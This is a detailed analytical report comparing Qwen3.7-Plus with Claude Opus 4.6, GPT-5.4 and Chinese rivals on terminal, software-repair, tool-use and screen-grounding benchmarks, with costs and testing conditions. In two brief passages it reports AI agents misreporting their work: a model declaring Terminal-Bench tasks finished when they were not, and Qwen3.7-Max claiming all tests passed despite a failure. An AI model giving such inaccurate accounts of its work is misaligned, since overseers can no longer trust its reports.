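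A user of the same site, zhiyuanhusf (2026), tried to reproduce the result in *TB2 evaluation progress*. Qwen3.6-27B and some further-trained versions of it scored roughly 58% to 60%, close to Alibaba's figure, with 24 processors, 48 GB of memory and 12 times the normal time limit. Qwen3.6-27B scored about 45.5% under each task's own limits on time, processors and memory. That difference of around 14 points is nearly three times the lead that Alibaba reported for Qwen3.7-Plus.

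The limits may not explain all of that difference. Each score comes from a single run. In the tests with looser limits, some tasks ran for 8 to 14 hours or got stuck, so only 85 to 88 of the 89 produced a result. The stricter test also ran 20 tasks at once instead of eight, which may have slowed the model's replies. More time would not have prevented every failure, since in most failed attempts the model had reported the task finished when it was not.

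Qwen3.7-Plus is a newer model and may be faster or need less computing power, so it would be a mistake to subtract 14 points from its score. But the rerun indicates that Alibaba's reported score for Qwen3.6-27B was reproducible under settings close to the ones it disclosed, and that this score was not a good guide to the model's performance under the benchmark's normal limits.

Alibaba also changed its settings between models. It gave Qwen3.7-Max a time limit two hours longer than Qwen3.6-27B's, but fewer processors and half the memory. Part of the improvement from Qwen3.6-Plus to Qwen3.7-Plus may therefore come from a longer time limit, although the settings for both of those models are unknown.

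### Faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0

The tasks were another source of error. Buchanan and colleagues audited all 89 and found defects in 28, almost a third. AI agents gathered user complaints and records of earlier attempts, looked for faults and suggested repairs. Human maintainers then decided which repairs to accept. They released the corrected set as Terminal-Bench 2.1 in May 2026, before Alibaba published Qwen3.7-Plus's score on version 2.0.

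In 16 of the faulty tasks, the instruction and the tests disagreed. In query-optimize, for example, the tests required the agent to leave a database file unchanged, but the instruction didn't mention this. Twelve tasks had broken because software or web pages they relied on had changed since release, and eight had problems with their environment, such as too little memory. Some tasks had more than one defect.

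The tests had often rejected valid solutions. On polyglot-c-py, the average pass rate across agents rose from 5% to 80% after the repair, and on sam-cell-seg it rose from zero to 53.3%. Some repairs made a task stricter. The old version of overfull-hbox had accepted wrong answers because of a setup fault, and its pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%. The Yelp task, which the benchmark calls train-fasttext, was also among the 28. Its tests needed correcting, but it remained extremely hard, with an average pass rate of 5% before the repair and 3.3% after.

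Claude Opus 4.6 benefited most. Its score in Claude Code rose by 12.1 points, according to Terminal-Bench. That is almost 11 tasks and more than twice Alibaba's reported lead. The gain may have been different in Terminus 2, the harness used for the 65.4% score. Still, faults in version 2.0 of the test may have lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score more than those of most other models.

The repairs could explain most of the rise in Claude Opus 4.6's score in Alibaba's later figures for version 2.1, since the rise is close to the gain that Terminal-Bench measured. They do not explain the fall in Qwen3.7-Plus's score. Across the 19 agents that Buchanan's team tested on both versions, the trend was for a score of 70.3% on version 2.0 to correspond to about 75% on version 2.1. The paper mentions a fall in overall score only for the two weakest agents, both below 40%.

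Individual scores changed, but the order of the 19 agents stayed almost the same, and no agent moved more than three places. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

This makes version 2.0 reasonably reliable for separating strong agents from weak ones, and it counts against dismissing Alibaba's 70.3% as a product of faulty tasks. But a high correlation is weak evidence about the order of agents with similar scores. If only two neighbours in a ranking of 19 agents swapped places, the correlation would be 0.998. If nine separate pairs of neighbours swapped, it would be 0.984, still higher than the value in the audit.

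Some models with close scores changed places on the corrected version. With extra time, GLM-5.1 solved eight more tasks than it had on the original and overtook GPT-5.4, whose total barely changed. Under the normal limits, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code climbed three places. Buchanan's team did not test Qwen3.7-Plus, whose position relative to Claude Opus 4.6 could also have changed.

The stable order also depends on consistent test conditions, which Alibaba's comparison probably lacks. Buchanan's team tested the agents itself and used the normal limits for both versions, so the repairs were the main difference. The high correlation therefore doesn't show that a ranking is reliable when it combines one company's score from a five-hour limit with another's from a shorter one.

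## What did outside testers find?

Outside testers found no clear lead for Qwen3.7-Plus over Claude Opus 4.6. The two models practically tied in the only direct comparison on terminal tasks, by Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models. GPT-5.4 scored higher than both. Vals AI gave Qwen3.7-Plus 52.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with one fewer successful attempt than the older Qwen3.6-Plus. The clearest advantage of Qwen3.7-Plus was its cost, about 19 cents per solved task.

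### Vals AI's scores on version 2.0

Vals AI last updated its table for version 2.0 on 4 June 2026, two days after the Qwen team announced Qwen3.7-Plus. The table doesn't include Qwen3.7-Plus because Vals AI had stopped testing new releases on version 2.0, judging that scores had become too high for it to be useful. It does include Qwen3.7-Max and the main rivals, all tested with Terminus 2.

| Model | Reported score | Outside score from Vals AI | Difference in points |
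|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 69.7% | 59.2% | −10.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.4% | 58.4% | −7.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.1% | 58.4% | −16.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 66.7% | 57.3% | −9.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.9% | 56.2% | −11.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 63.5% | 53.9% | −9.6 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 61.6% | 44.9% | −16.7 |

(Vals AI lists the DeepSeek model only as "DeepSeek V4". This is probably the Pro version.)

All seven Vals AI scores are lower than the companies' own, by about 12 points on average. If luck were the only cause, some would have been higher. The companies' scores may still be accurate, because they can choose a long time limit or powerful hardware, while Vals AI appears to keep to the benchmark's normal limits.

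Vals AI's score for the smaller Qwen3.6-27B supports this explanation. It was 44.9%, almost the same as the 45.5% that the Hugging Face user got under each task's own limits, and about 14 points below Alibaba's figure.

The differences between the reported scores and Vals AI's also vary enough to change the order of the models. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped the least, while GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-Plus dropped more than twice as much. Claude Opus 4.6 leads Qwen3.6-Plus by 3.8 points in the reported scores and by 13.5 points in Vals AI's table.

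Alibaba's two models in the table lost 10.5 and 16.7 points. A loss in that range would put Qwen3.7-Plus between 53.6% and 59.8% on version 2.0, a range that includes Claude Opus 4.6's 58.4%. This is a guess, because Vals AI never ran Qwen3.7-Plus on that version, but it shows how easily a 4.9-point lead could disappear once both models face the same limits. Qwen3.7-Max, which Alibaba scored almost the same as Plus, had a reported lead of 4.3 points over Claude Opus 4.6, but Vals AI found a lead of less than one point.

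GPT-5.4 lost so many points mostly because the harness changed. OpenAI got its 75.1% with Codex, according to *Opus 4.6 vs GPT Codex 5.3 vs GPT 5.4*, a web page that combines the companies' published charts. A table on Snorkel AI's site shows that Terminal-Bench's own team got 76.0% for GPT-5.4 with Codex on version 2.0 but only 55.1% with Terminus 2. The 76.0% result supports OpenAI's figure for people who use Codex.

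Outside scores for Claude Opus 4.6 with Terminus 2 range from 58.4% (Vals AI) to 62.9% (the public leaderboard). LayerLens' *Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench (Terminus-2)* gives 58.8%, the best of the 21 models LayerLens had tested. LayerLens may have used a different version of the benchmark, since its score fits either 157 passes in 267 attempts at version 2.0 or 47 passes on the original's 80 tasks. Anthropic's own score of 65.4% is higher than all three.

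Small gaps in Vals AI's table mean very little. Most of its scores for these models correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 89, which suggests a single run each. If so, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each solved 52 tasks, Kimi K2.6 solved 51, DeepSeek V4 50, GLM-5.1 48 and Qwen3.6-Plus 40. Another run could easily reorder the first five, but Qwen3.6-Plus's gap is harder to attribute to chance.

### Qwen3.7-Plus on version 2.1

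Vals AI did test Qwen3.7-Plus on Terminal-Bench 2.1, again with Terminus 2. The percentages here are consistent with three attempts at each of the 89 tasks, or 267 attempts per model. The pass counts in this table are calculated from those percentages.

| Model | Score on version 2.1 | Passes in 267 attempts | Change from version 2.0 in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 61.05% | 163 | +1.9 |
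| GLM-5.1 | 56.93% | 152 | +3.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 53.56% | 143 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 53.18% | 142 | +8.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 52.81% | 141 | not tested on 2.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 50.19% | 134 | −6.0 |

Alibaba reported that Qwen3.7-Plus scored 8.7 points higher than Qwen3.6-Plus on version 2.0. Vals AI found no improvement on version 2.1, where the newer model had one fewer pass. If the tasks are treated as a sample of terminal work in general, the standard error of the difference between two models in this table is roughly 6 or 7 points, so the result is compatible with a real improvement of 8.7 points. But Vals AI used the same harness for both models, which makes this comparison better matched than most, and the result gives buyers no reason to expect a large gain on terminal tasks.

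The score is also 11.2 points below the 64.0% Alibaba later published for Qwen3.7-Plus on version 2.1. That gap is typical of those in the earlier table, so Alibaba's score for Qwen3.7-Plus doesn't look unusually inflated.

Qwen3.7-Max passed 22 more attempts than Qwen3.7-Plus, a lead of 8.2 points. That is only a little larger than the standard error, but Max is also clearly ahead in Alibaba's later figures, so Plus's tiny lead at launch now looks like the exception.

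Among the Chinese rivals, GLM-5.1 scored about 4 points higher than Qwen3.7-Plus, Kimi K2.6 scored less than one point higher, and DeepSeek V4 scored about 3 points lower. None of these gaps is large enough to show which model is better. At launch, Alibaba reported that Qwen3.7-Plus led all three, by 2.4 points over DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 6.8 over GLM-5.1.

### Why scores from the two versions cannot be combined

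Vals AI's table for version 2.1 has no entry for Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Both scored 58.4% on version 2.0, but that can't be compared reliably with Qwen3.7-Plus's score on version 2.1, which is 5.6 points lower, because the benchmark's developers changed 28 of the 89 tasks and the changes did not affect every model equally.

Adding the same number of points to every old score would not correct for the repairs, because the models' scores changed by different amounts. In Vals AI's results, DeepSeek V4 fell by 6.0 points between the versions, while GPT-5.4 mini rose by 9.7. Some of this difference is luck, particularly where the older score comes from a single run. Some comes from the repairs, since a model gains only if it could already solve a task that the old version wrongly marked as failed or gave too few resources.

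In its announcement, the Terminal-Bench team also credits outside companies with helping to find the faults. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.1, had produced its own corrected set, and this contributed to 11 of the 28 repairs. A company is most likely to notice the faults that lowered its own model's score. This is another reason why the effect of the repairs could differ between models, even if the repairs are correct.

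Terminal-Bench's tests of 14 model-harness pairings on both versions also show how much the harness matters. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 12.1 points in Claude Code but only 0.9 in Terminus 2, from 62.9% to 63.8%. GPT-5.4 lost 0.3 points in Terminus 2 and gained 1.3 in Codex.

The small gain in Terminus 2 makes Alibaba's later figure of 78.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 on version 2.1 harder to explain. The repairs explain the rise from 65.4% only if the 78.2% came from Claude Code or something similar. If Alibaba's table used Terminus 2 throughout, its score for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than 14 points above what the benchmark's team measured.

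A rougher comparison uses the same benchmark version for both models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Terminus 2, the Terminal-Bench team measured 63.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and Vals AI measured 52.8% for Qwen3.7-Plus. Claude Opus 4.6 is 11 points ahead, but different organisations ran the tests, so the comparison depends on how closely their results usually agree.

Vals AI's scores agree well with the Terminal-Bench team's for most models. Eight other models have scores from both with Terminus 2 on version 2.1, counting the team's leaderboard and its 14 test pairings. For six of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the two scores are within three points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5.8 points higher at Vals AI, and GPT-5.4 mini scored almost 18 points higher there. The time limit probably contributed to GPT-5.4 mini's gap, since more time greatly improved its results in Terminus 2.

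The 11-point gap is somewhat less than twice its standard error when that error accounts for the choice of tasks. This is moderate evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 is better than Qwen3.7-Plus in Terminus 2 under normal limits, whereas Alibaba's launch result had Qwen3.7-Plus ahead. The same method gives a score of 54.8% for GPT-5.4, two points above Qwen3.7-Plus. GPT-5.4 scored 77.3% with Codex.

Vals AI's results with other harnesses deserve more suspicion. It measured 57.3% for GPT-5.5 in Codex, while the public leaderboard lists 83.4% for the same pairing. Neither table explains the 26-point difference. The discrepancy shows that outside testers' scores can be as questionable as those developers report for their own models, but it does not affect the Terminus 2 results used here.

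### A direct comparison on Terminal-Bench Hard

Artificial Analysis tested Qwen3.7-Plus, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the same tasks with the same harness. Its test, Terminal-Bench Hard, has 44 difficult tasks from the original Terminal-Bench dataset as it stood in August 2025. It is not part of version 2.0, but the two share some tasks, including one involving Yelp. In other tasks, the agent must play the text adventure Zork, install Windows XP or recover a lost password.

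Artificial Analysis ran each task three times with the Terminus 2 harness. It allowed two hours and at most 100 steps for each task, where a step is one round of reading the terminal and sending commands. In practice, attempts reached the step limit before the time limit. Terminal-Bench's developers had rejected a step limit as impractical, but Artificial Analysis could set one because it ran every model in the same harness.

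Several sites republish the company's scores for the compared models. MEO Advisors' list, dated 7 June 2026, has most of them. *Claude Opus 4.6 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort)*, a page of benchmark figures, adds that model's score with full reasoning. LLMBase's *Claude Opus 4.6 (Non-reasoning, High Effort) vs. GPT-5.4 (xhigh)* gives Claude Opus 4.6's score with reasoning turned off. Every percentage is consistent with a whole number of passes in 132 attempts.

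| Model | Terminal-Bench Hard | Passes in 132 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 57.6% | 76 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 50.8% | 67 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no reasoning | 48.5% | 64 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 47.0% | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 46.2% | 61 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.2% | 61 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 43.9% | 58 |
| GLM-5.1 | 43.2% | 57 |

Qwen3.7-Plus passed one more attempt than Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, the setting named in Alibaba's charts, and two fewer than Claude Opus 4.6 without reasoning. With 44 tasks, the standard error of the difference between two scores is about 9 or 10 points. The result is therefore compatible with the 4.9-point lead Alibaba reported for Qwen3.7-Plus, and equally with a lead of that size for Claude Opus 4.6.

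Claude Opus 4.6 did better here without reasoning than with it, though the difference is only three attempts and could be chance. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6* (2026) noted this when the model came out in February and found that maximum effort gave the higher score on most other tests. A company that compares its own model with "Opus 4.6 Max" may therefore not be using Claude's best setting for terminal tasks.

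GPT-5.4 leads Qwen3.7-Plus by 10.6 points, the largest gap between Qwen3.7-Plus and any other model from Alibaba's June comparison. The gap is only slightly more than one standard error, so this test alone would not prove much. But GPT-5.4 also does very well in Codex, and the time limit explains why Vals AI's results looked so different.

In Vals AI's tests on version 2.0, GPT-5.4 used the fewest tokens of the compared models, about 169,000 per task, but took the longest, averaging 17 minutes and 8 seconds. LLMBase lists a 165-second wait for GPT-5.4's first word of output at this reasoning level, compared with 1.6 seconds for Claude Opus 4.6 without reasoning. A model that pauses this long runs out of time on many attempts under an ordinary limit, but on far fewer when each task allows two hours.

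Artificial Analysis limited each attempt to a total of one million input tokens, which may instead have lowered Qwen3.7-Plus's score. Terminus 2 resends earlier material at every step, so the total grows quickly. At Vals AI, Qwen3.7-Plus averaged 624,000 tokens per task on version 2.1, so some attempts probably used more than a million. Artificial Analysis says its limits mainly stopped models stuck in unsuccessful loops and had no consistent effect on scores that it could see.

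The improvement over Qwen3.6-Plus is 3.1 points, or four more successful attempts. Across this test and Vals AI's, outside testers found a gain of zero to about three points, while Alibaba reported 8.7. All three figures have wide margins of error and come from different sets of tasks, but a small improvement would fit them best.

### The Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis also combines its tests into a single score, the Intelligence Index. Qwen3.7-Plus scored 53.3 at release, according to Design for Online's *Qwen*, a page that republishes the data and calls it preliminary. That score ranked the model 11th of the 374 on that site.

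The score is from version 4.0 of the index, which was in use from January to June 2026. Its ten tests, listed on glia.ca, range from office work and terminal tasks to unpublished physics problems. Artificial Analysis replaced several of the tests in June, so scores from different versions are not comparable.

On version 4.0, GPT-5.4 scored 56.8, according to *GPT-5.4 (xhigh)*, and Qwen3.7-Max scored 56.6, according to Overchat AI. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.9 at maximum effort and 46.5 without reasoning. Dataconomy's *Qwen3.6 Plus* (2026) lists a score of 50 for Alibaba's previous model. Qwen3.7-Plus therefore scored about three points above its predecessor, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, and 3.5 points below GPT-5.4.

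Qwen3.7-Plus and Claude Opus 4.6 are only 0.4 points apart on the index, but their scores on some individual tests differ widely. On IFBench, which checks whether a model obeys precise instructions about its answer, Qwen3.7-Plus scored 78% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.1%. Even if IFBench made up just one-twentieth of the index, that gap would add more than a point to Qwen3.7-Plus's total. Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher on reasoning over long documents, with 70.7% to Qwen3.7-Plus's 65%. Artificial Analysis dropped IFBench from the index in version 4.1, the same month that Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Plus.

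On the separate Coding Index, Qwen3.7-Plus scored 46.5, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.1 and GPT-5.4 scored 57.2. The index adds little new information about terminal work, because the published scores fit a formula in which Terminal-Bench Hard counts for two-thirds and SciCode, a test of programming for scientific research, for one-third. Claude Opus 4.6's small lead over Qwen3.7-Plus comes entirely from SciCode.

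### Android Bench and Arena

Google's Android Bench, which tests how well language models write software for Android phones, could have offered another direct comparison, but Claude Opus 4.6 was archived before the Qwen models were added. Android Developers' *Changelog* (2026) shows that Google archived Opus 4.6 in June, added Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.7-Max on 8 July, and still listed Opus 4.6 as archived that day.

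That same day, Google moved the whole test to Harbor, the software that also runs Terminal-Bench. An archived result for Claude Opus 4.6 would therefore come from the older set-up, and any difference between it and a new result for Qwen3.7-Plus could be due to the move. GPT-5.4, which Google added in April, was not among the models it listed as archived in June or July. The changelog gives no scores.

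Qwen3.7-Plus ranked 16th on Arena for questions about images, according to Overchat AI, a company that sells access to chatbots. Atlas Cloud, which sells access to the model, quotes Alibaba's own announcement, which gave higher rankings under the company's name: "Alibaba #6 in Text, #5 in Vision".

Both rankings can be correct, because the one Alibaba gave is of companies rather than models. If a few companies each have several models near the top, the 16th-best model can belong to the fifth-best company. Both rankings date from around the preview in May, so the released model may have performed somewhat differently. Neither is strong evidence of how well the model handles terminal tasks, because Arena's visitors vote on finished answers.

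### Prices

Qwen3.7-Plus is much cheaper than the American models. These are the standard prices per million tokens outside China. Output includes any reasoning the model writes before its answer.

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | $0.40 | $1.60 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | $0.50 | $3.00 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | $2.50 | $7.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $15.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | $25.00 |

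The prices for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 come from LLMBase, and those for Qwen3.6-Plus from Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 Plus*. Claude Opus 4.6 costs 12.5 times as much as Qwen3.7-Plus for input and almost 16 times as much for output.

Some accounts give the output price of Qwen3.7-Plus as $2.40 instead of $1.60. Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing* confirms the lower price. It lists international prices of 2.998 yuan per million input tokens and 11.991 yuan per million output tokens. Output therefore costs four times as much as input, and four times the $0.40 input price is $1.60. The $2.40 figure probably belongs to Qwen3.5-Plus, an older model with almost the same input price, whose output costs six times as much as its input. LLMBase's separate page for Qwen3.7-Plus gives $1.16, which matches neither figure and is probably a mistake.

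The actual bill depends on where and how a customer uses the model:

- A request with more than 256,000 input tokens costs three times as much per token, at $1.20 for input and $4.80 for output. The higher rate applies to the whole request. An agent that uses more than 256,000 tokens over many shorter requests still pays the lower rate.
- Input that the service has recently processed and stored, known as cached input, costs only $0.08 per million tokens, according to LLM Gateway's listing of Alibaba Cloud's prices.
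- Customers who let Alibaba process their requests in any region can pay less. CometAPI puts this "Global" price at $0.276 for input and $1.101 for output.
- Alibaba has also offered a temporary 20% discount.

### Cost per solved task

Token prices alone can mislead, because one model may need far more tokens than another for the same job. Vals AI records the average cost per attempt. Dividing this by the pass rate gives the cost per solved task, including failed attempts. For Qwen3.7-Plus, that is $0.10 divided by 0.528, or about $0.19. The figures below all come from version 2.1.

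| Model | Cost per attempt | Tokens per attempt | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | $0.10 | 624,000 | $0.19 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $0.14 | 264,000 | $0.26 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | $0.20 | 275,000 | $0.38 |
| GLM-5.1 | $0.23 | 592,000 | $0.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 | $0.24 | 447,000 | $0.48 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | $0.33 | 249,000 | $0.54 |

Qwen3.7-Plus solved as many tasks as Qwen3.6-Plus for half the money and was about two minutes faster per attempt. This is the strongest outside evidence for the newer model on terminal work. A model that fails a task once will often fail it again, so the 19-cent average does not mean that a customer can get every task solved by paying for enough attempts.

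Costs for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are available only from version 2.0. Vals AI recorded $1.14 per attempt for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.51 for GPT-5.4, or $1.95 and $0.87 per solved task. Claude Opus 4.6 was about ten times as expensive as Qwen3.7-Plus, and GPT-5.4 was four to five times as expensive. These ratios are approximate because costs changed between the versions. Qwen3.7-Max's cost per attempt, for example, fell from $0.72 to $0.33. Even an error of that size would leave Qwen3.7-Plus far cheaper than Claude Opus 4.6.

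The cost was low even though Qwen3.7-Plus used more than twice as many tokens as Qwen3.6-Plus. At the standard input price, 624,000 tokens would cost $0.25, even if none of them were the more expensive output tokens. Vals AI's figure of $0.10 is possible only if the service charged for many of the tokens at the cached rate. Terminal work suits caching because an agent resends much of the same record at every step.

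A customer whose software doesn't use caching would pay at least $0.47 per solved task at the standard international price. That is more than Vals AI's figure for Qwen3.6-Plus, which seems to have benefited less from caching, and about the same as its figure for DeepSeek V4.

Vals AI's table also includes a cheaper capable model, MiMo V2.5 Pro from the Chinese company Xiaomi. It passed 57.3% of attempts at $0.04 each, or about $0.07 per solved task. Vals AI may have tested it after a price cut, so the cost difference when Qwen3.7-Plus launched could have been smaller. MiMo V2.5 Pro was already available at that time, but Alibaba's published comparison does not include it.

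## How does it compare at software repair, tool use and operating screens?

Qwen3.7-Plus is close to Claude Opus 4.6 at repairing software and probably a little behind it at using tools. Its largest reported lead is in finding where to click on a crowded screen, where Alibaba gives it a score of 79.0%, compared with 49.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. That skill has not carried over to long office jobs. On OSWorld 2.0, an outside test in which a typical task takes a person about an hour and a half, Qwen3.7-Plus appears to have finished 3 of 108 tasks.

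### Software repair

In the SWE-bench benchmarks, an agent repairs faults in open-source software, and automatic tests check each repair. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, all in Python. SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, is harder and has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit. SWE-bench Multilingual has similar tasks in several programming languages.

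All the scores in this table are reported scores.

| Test | Qwen3.7-Plus | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kimi K2.6 | Qwen3.7-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.6% | – | 80.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 57.6% | 57.3% | – | 59.5% | 60.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 75.8% | 77.8% | – | – | 78.3% |

Most of these scores come from Digital Applied's copy of Alibaba's launch tables. The Multilingual scores for Qwen3.7-Plus and Claude Opus 4.6 come from LLM Stats' comparison page, *Claude Opus 4.6 vs Qwen3.7-Plus* (2026). Alibaba Cloud's announcement of Qwen3.7-Max confirms both rivals' scores on SWE-bench Verified and all three scores for Max.

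Qwen3.7-Plus scores 57.6% on SWE-bench Pro, only about two tasks out of 731 ahead of Claude Opus 4.6's 57.3%. In one passage, Digital Applied mistakenly describes Qwen3.7-Plus's score as the lower of the two.

On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.6 leads Qwen3.7-Plus by 3.1 points (15 or 16 tasks). If the tasks are a sample of software repairs in general, the standard error of that difference is about 2.6 points, so the lead is weak evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 is better. There is stronger evidence that Qwen3.7-Max is better than Qwen3.7-Plus, which it leads by 2.7, 3.0 and 2.5 points on the three tests. Luck could explain any one of these gaps, but three of similar size in the same direction suggest a small real difference.

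Alibaba tested Max in its own harness, which gives the model a command line and a file-editing tool, with a context window of 200,000 tokens. It presumably did the same for Plus. The SWE-bench Pro comparison is the best matched of the three because Alibaba says it ran all the compared models on its corrected tasks. But Alibaba also decided which tasks needed correcting, and its scores may differ from those other testers get on the original tasks.

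The reseller Atlas Cloud ran a small test of three Qwen models on repairing ten faulty programs, using a harness called Stirrup, and then checked the repaired code in a separate environment. An early-access version of Qwen3.7-Plus fixed all ten, while Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen3.6-Plus each fixed nine. Qwen3.7-Plus was also the fastest, taking 205 seconds for the set, compared with 249 for Qwen3.7-Max and 334 for Qwen3.6-Plus.

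A lead of one task in a single run means very little, and the task that separated the models was unusual. A function was hiding errors by returning an empty result whenever it received invalid data. Max made it raise an error for all invalid data, which many programmers would consider the cleaner repair. But the tests required an error for one invalid input and allowed a non-empty result for another. Plus wrote code that treated the two cases differently and passed. Max wrote in its summary that all the tests had passed, although the separate check found a failure.

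### Tool use and planning

MCP-Atlas tests whether a model can choose suitable outside tools, such as a search service or a database, and call them correctly. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to such tools.) Qwen3.7-Plus reportedly scores 73.2%, but whether that beats Claude Opus 4.6 depends on which published Claude score is used. LLM Stats lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 62.7%, 10.5 points below Qwen3.7-Plus, while Alibaba Cloud lists it at 75.8%, 2.6 points above.

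Alibaba's figure is the better one to use. The company ran the public portion of the test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, and probably did the same for Plus two weeks later. LLM Stats seems to have combined scores from different test setups. Alibaba also had no commercial reason to inflate a rival's score. On Alibaba's figures, Qwen3.7-Max is slightly ahead of both models, at 76.4%.

LLM Stats also lists a much larger gap on GDPval-AA, in which agents do professional work such as preparing documents and analyses. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.5% and Qwen3.7-Plus 31.5%. Artificial Analysis runs this test, so the scores presumably don't come from the models' developers. The gap is a reason not to treat the two models as interchangeable for office work, even though their Intelligence Index totals are almost equal.

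Alibaba's tables include DeepPlanning, a benchmark in which a model has to produce a long plan that meets many conditions at once, such as a trip of several days within a budget. According to The Decoder, Alibaba's charts put Qwen3.7-Plus first at long-horizon planning, but the article gives no score, so the size of the lead is unclear.

### Tests that Alibaba built itself

Alibaba also compares models on its own tests. It says QwenClawBench reflects what real users ask of OpenClaw-style agents. In QwenWebBench, models write web pages in seven categories, including games, animation and data visualization. According to Qwen's notes for Qwen3.6-27B, software displays each page automatically and a model that can read both code and images judges the result. The results are turned into an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. The rating reflects how often a model's pages beat those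 of the other models tested, but not whether the pages are good enough to use.

A company that tests its own product has a conflict of interest, and the conflict is greater when it also wrote the test. Alibaba decides which tasks to include, how to grade them and whether to publish the result. During development, its engineers can also see where a new model does badly on the test and work on those weaknesses. Even if everyone involved is honest, people who build both a model and a test are likely to bring the same idea of good work to both, and the model's training will reflect it.

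Alibaba has published QwenClawBench, so outsiders can check it, but QwenWebBench is internal and they can't check its ratings. Alibaba said that Qwen3.7-Max's score of 64.3 on QwenClawBench approached Claude Opus 4.6's, and didn't claim to beat it. That is some evidence that the benchmark wasn't designed only to favor Qwen models, since such a test would probably have put Max first.

### Finding the right place to click

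An agent that operates a screen has to turn an instruction such as "open the layer menu" into an exact point on a screenshot. This skill is called screen grounding, and ScreenSpot Pro tests it without requiring the agent to complete a whole task. The test has 1,581 instructions for professional desktop software on high-resolution screens, according to *AdaGround* (2026), a paper on improving screen grounding. Half of the targets measure 24 pixels or less on their shorter side, compared with a median of 85 pixels in ScreenSpot-v2, an easier test.

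| Model | Reported score on ScreenSpot Pro |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 79.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 68.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.5% |

Qwen3.7-Plus leads GPT-5.4 by 11.6 points, more than seven times the standard error, and Claude Opus 4.6 by 29.5 points, about 18 times the standard error. The test has so many instructions that chance is very unlikely to explain these gaps. The doubts are about how Alibaba set up the test for each model.

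Digital Applied says Alibaba ran ScreenSpot Pro and OSWorld-Verified, a test of whole desktop tasks, with thinking mode off. Thinking was probably off only for Alibaba's own model, since the charts list GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 at high reasoning levels. If so, Qwen3.7-Plus won without an aid that its rivals had, so the difference in settings does not explain its lead.

The choice of reasoning settings could still have helped Qwen3.7-Plus a little. Long reasoning may add nothing when the task is to point at a button, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly lower on Terminal-Bench Hard with maximum effort than with no reasoning. Alibaba could also have tested its own model with and without reasoning and published the higher score, while using a single setting for each rival. But nothing suggests that this choice would change a score by close to 30 points.

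Zoom could matter much more. Many agent programs let a model crop and enlarge part of a screenshot before choosing where to click. Digital Applied's copy of the comparison does not mention such tools for any model. If Alibaba showed each model one full screenshot and asked for one answer, the test measured only clicking without zoom. That would particularly disadvantage a model that receives a reduced copy of a large screenshot, because halving the image's width turns a 24-pixel button into a 12-pixel one.

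Research on zooming shows how much this can change a score:

- *GUI-Lens* (2026) improved all six models it tested on ScreenSpot Pro by having them work from a rough area down to an exact point. The models that were worst at direct clicking gained the most.
- *UI-Zoomer* (2026) found larger gains on ScreenSpot Pro than on tests with lower-resolution screens. Icons benefited slightly more than text, by 12.5 points compared with 11.1.
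- *MHVF* (2026) collected published results for a small model called OS-Atlas-7B. They range from 31.0% to 49.7%, depending on the method used to search the screen. The same list has OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 87.9% with the GUI-Lens method, well above Qwen3.7-Plus's 79.0%.

Claude Opus 4.6 has the lowest score in Alibaba's comparison, so it would probably gain more from zooming than Qwen3.7-Plus would. The 29.5-point gap is therefore a poor estimate of how the two would differ inside a well-built agent. Clicking without zooming is still useful because each zoom requires another request to the model, and requests cost far more with Claude Opus 4.6.

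The result also reflects what each company trained its models to do. *AdaGround* measured 51.3% without zooming for Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. That is slightly above Alibaba's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, a far more capable model in most other respects. *AdaGround* lists 17.1% for the version of Claude that Anthropic released for computer use in 2024.

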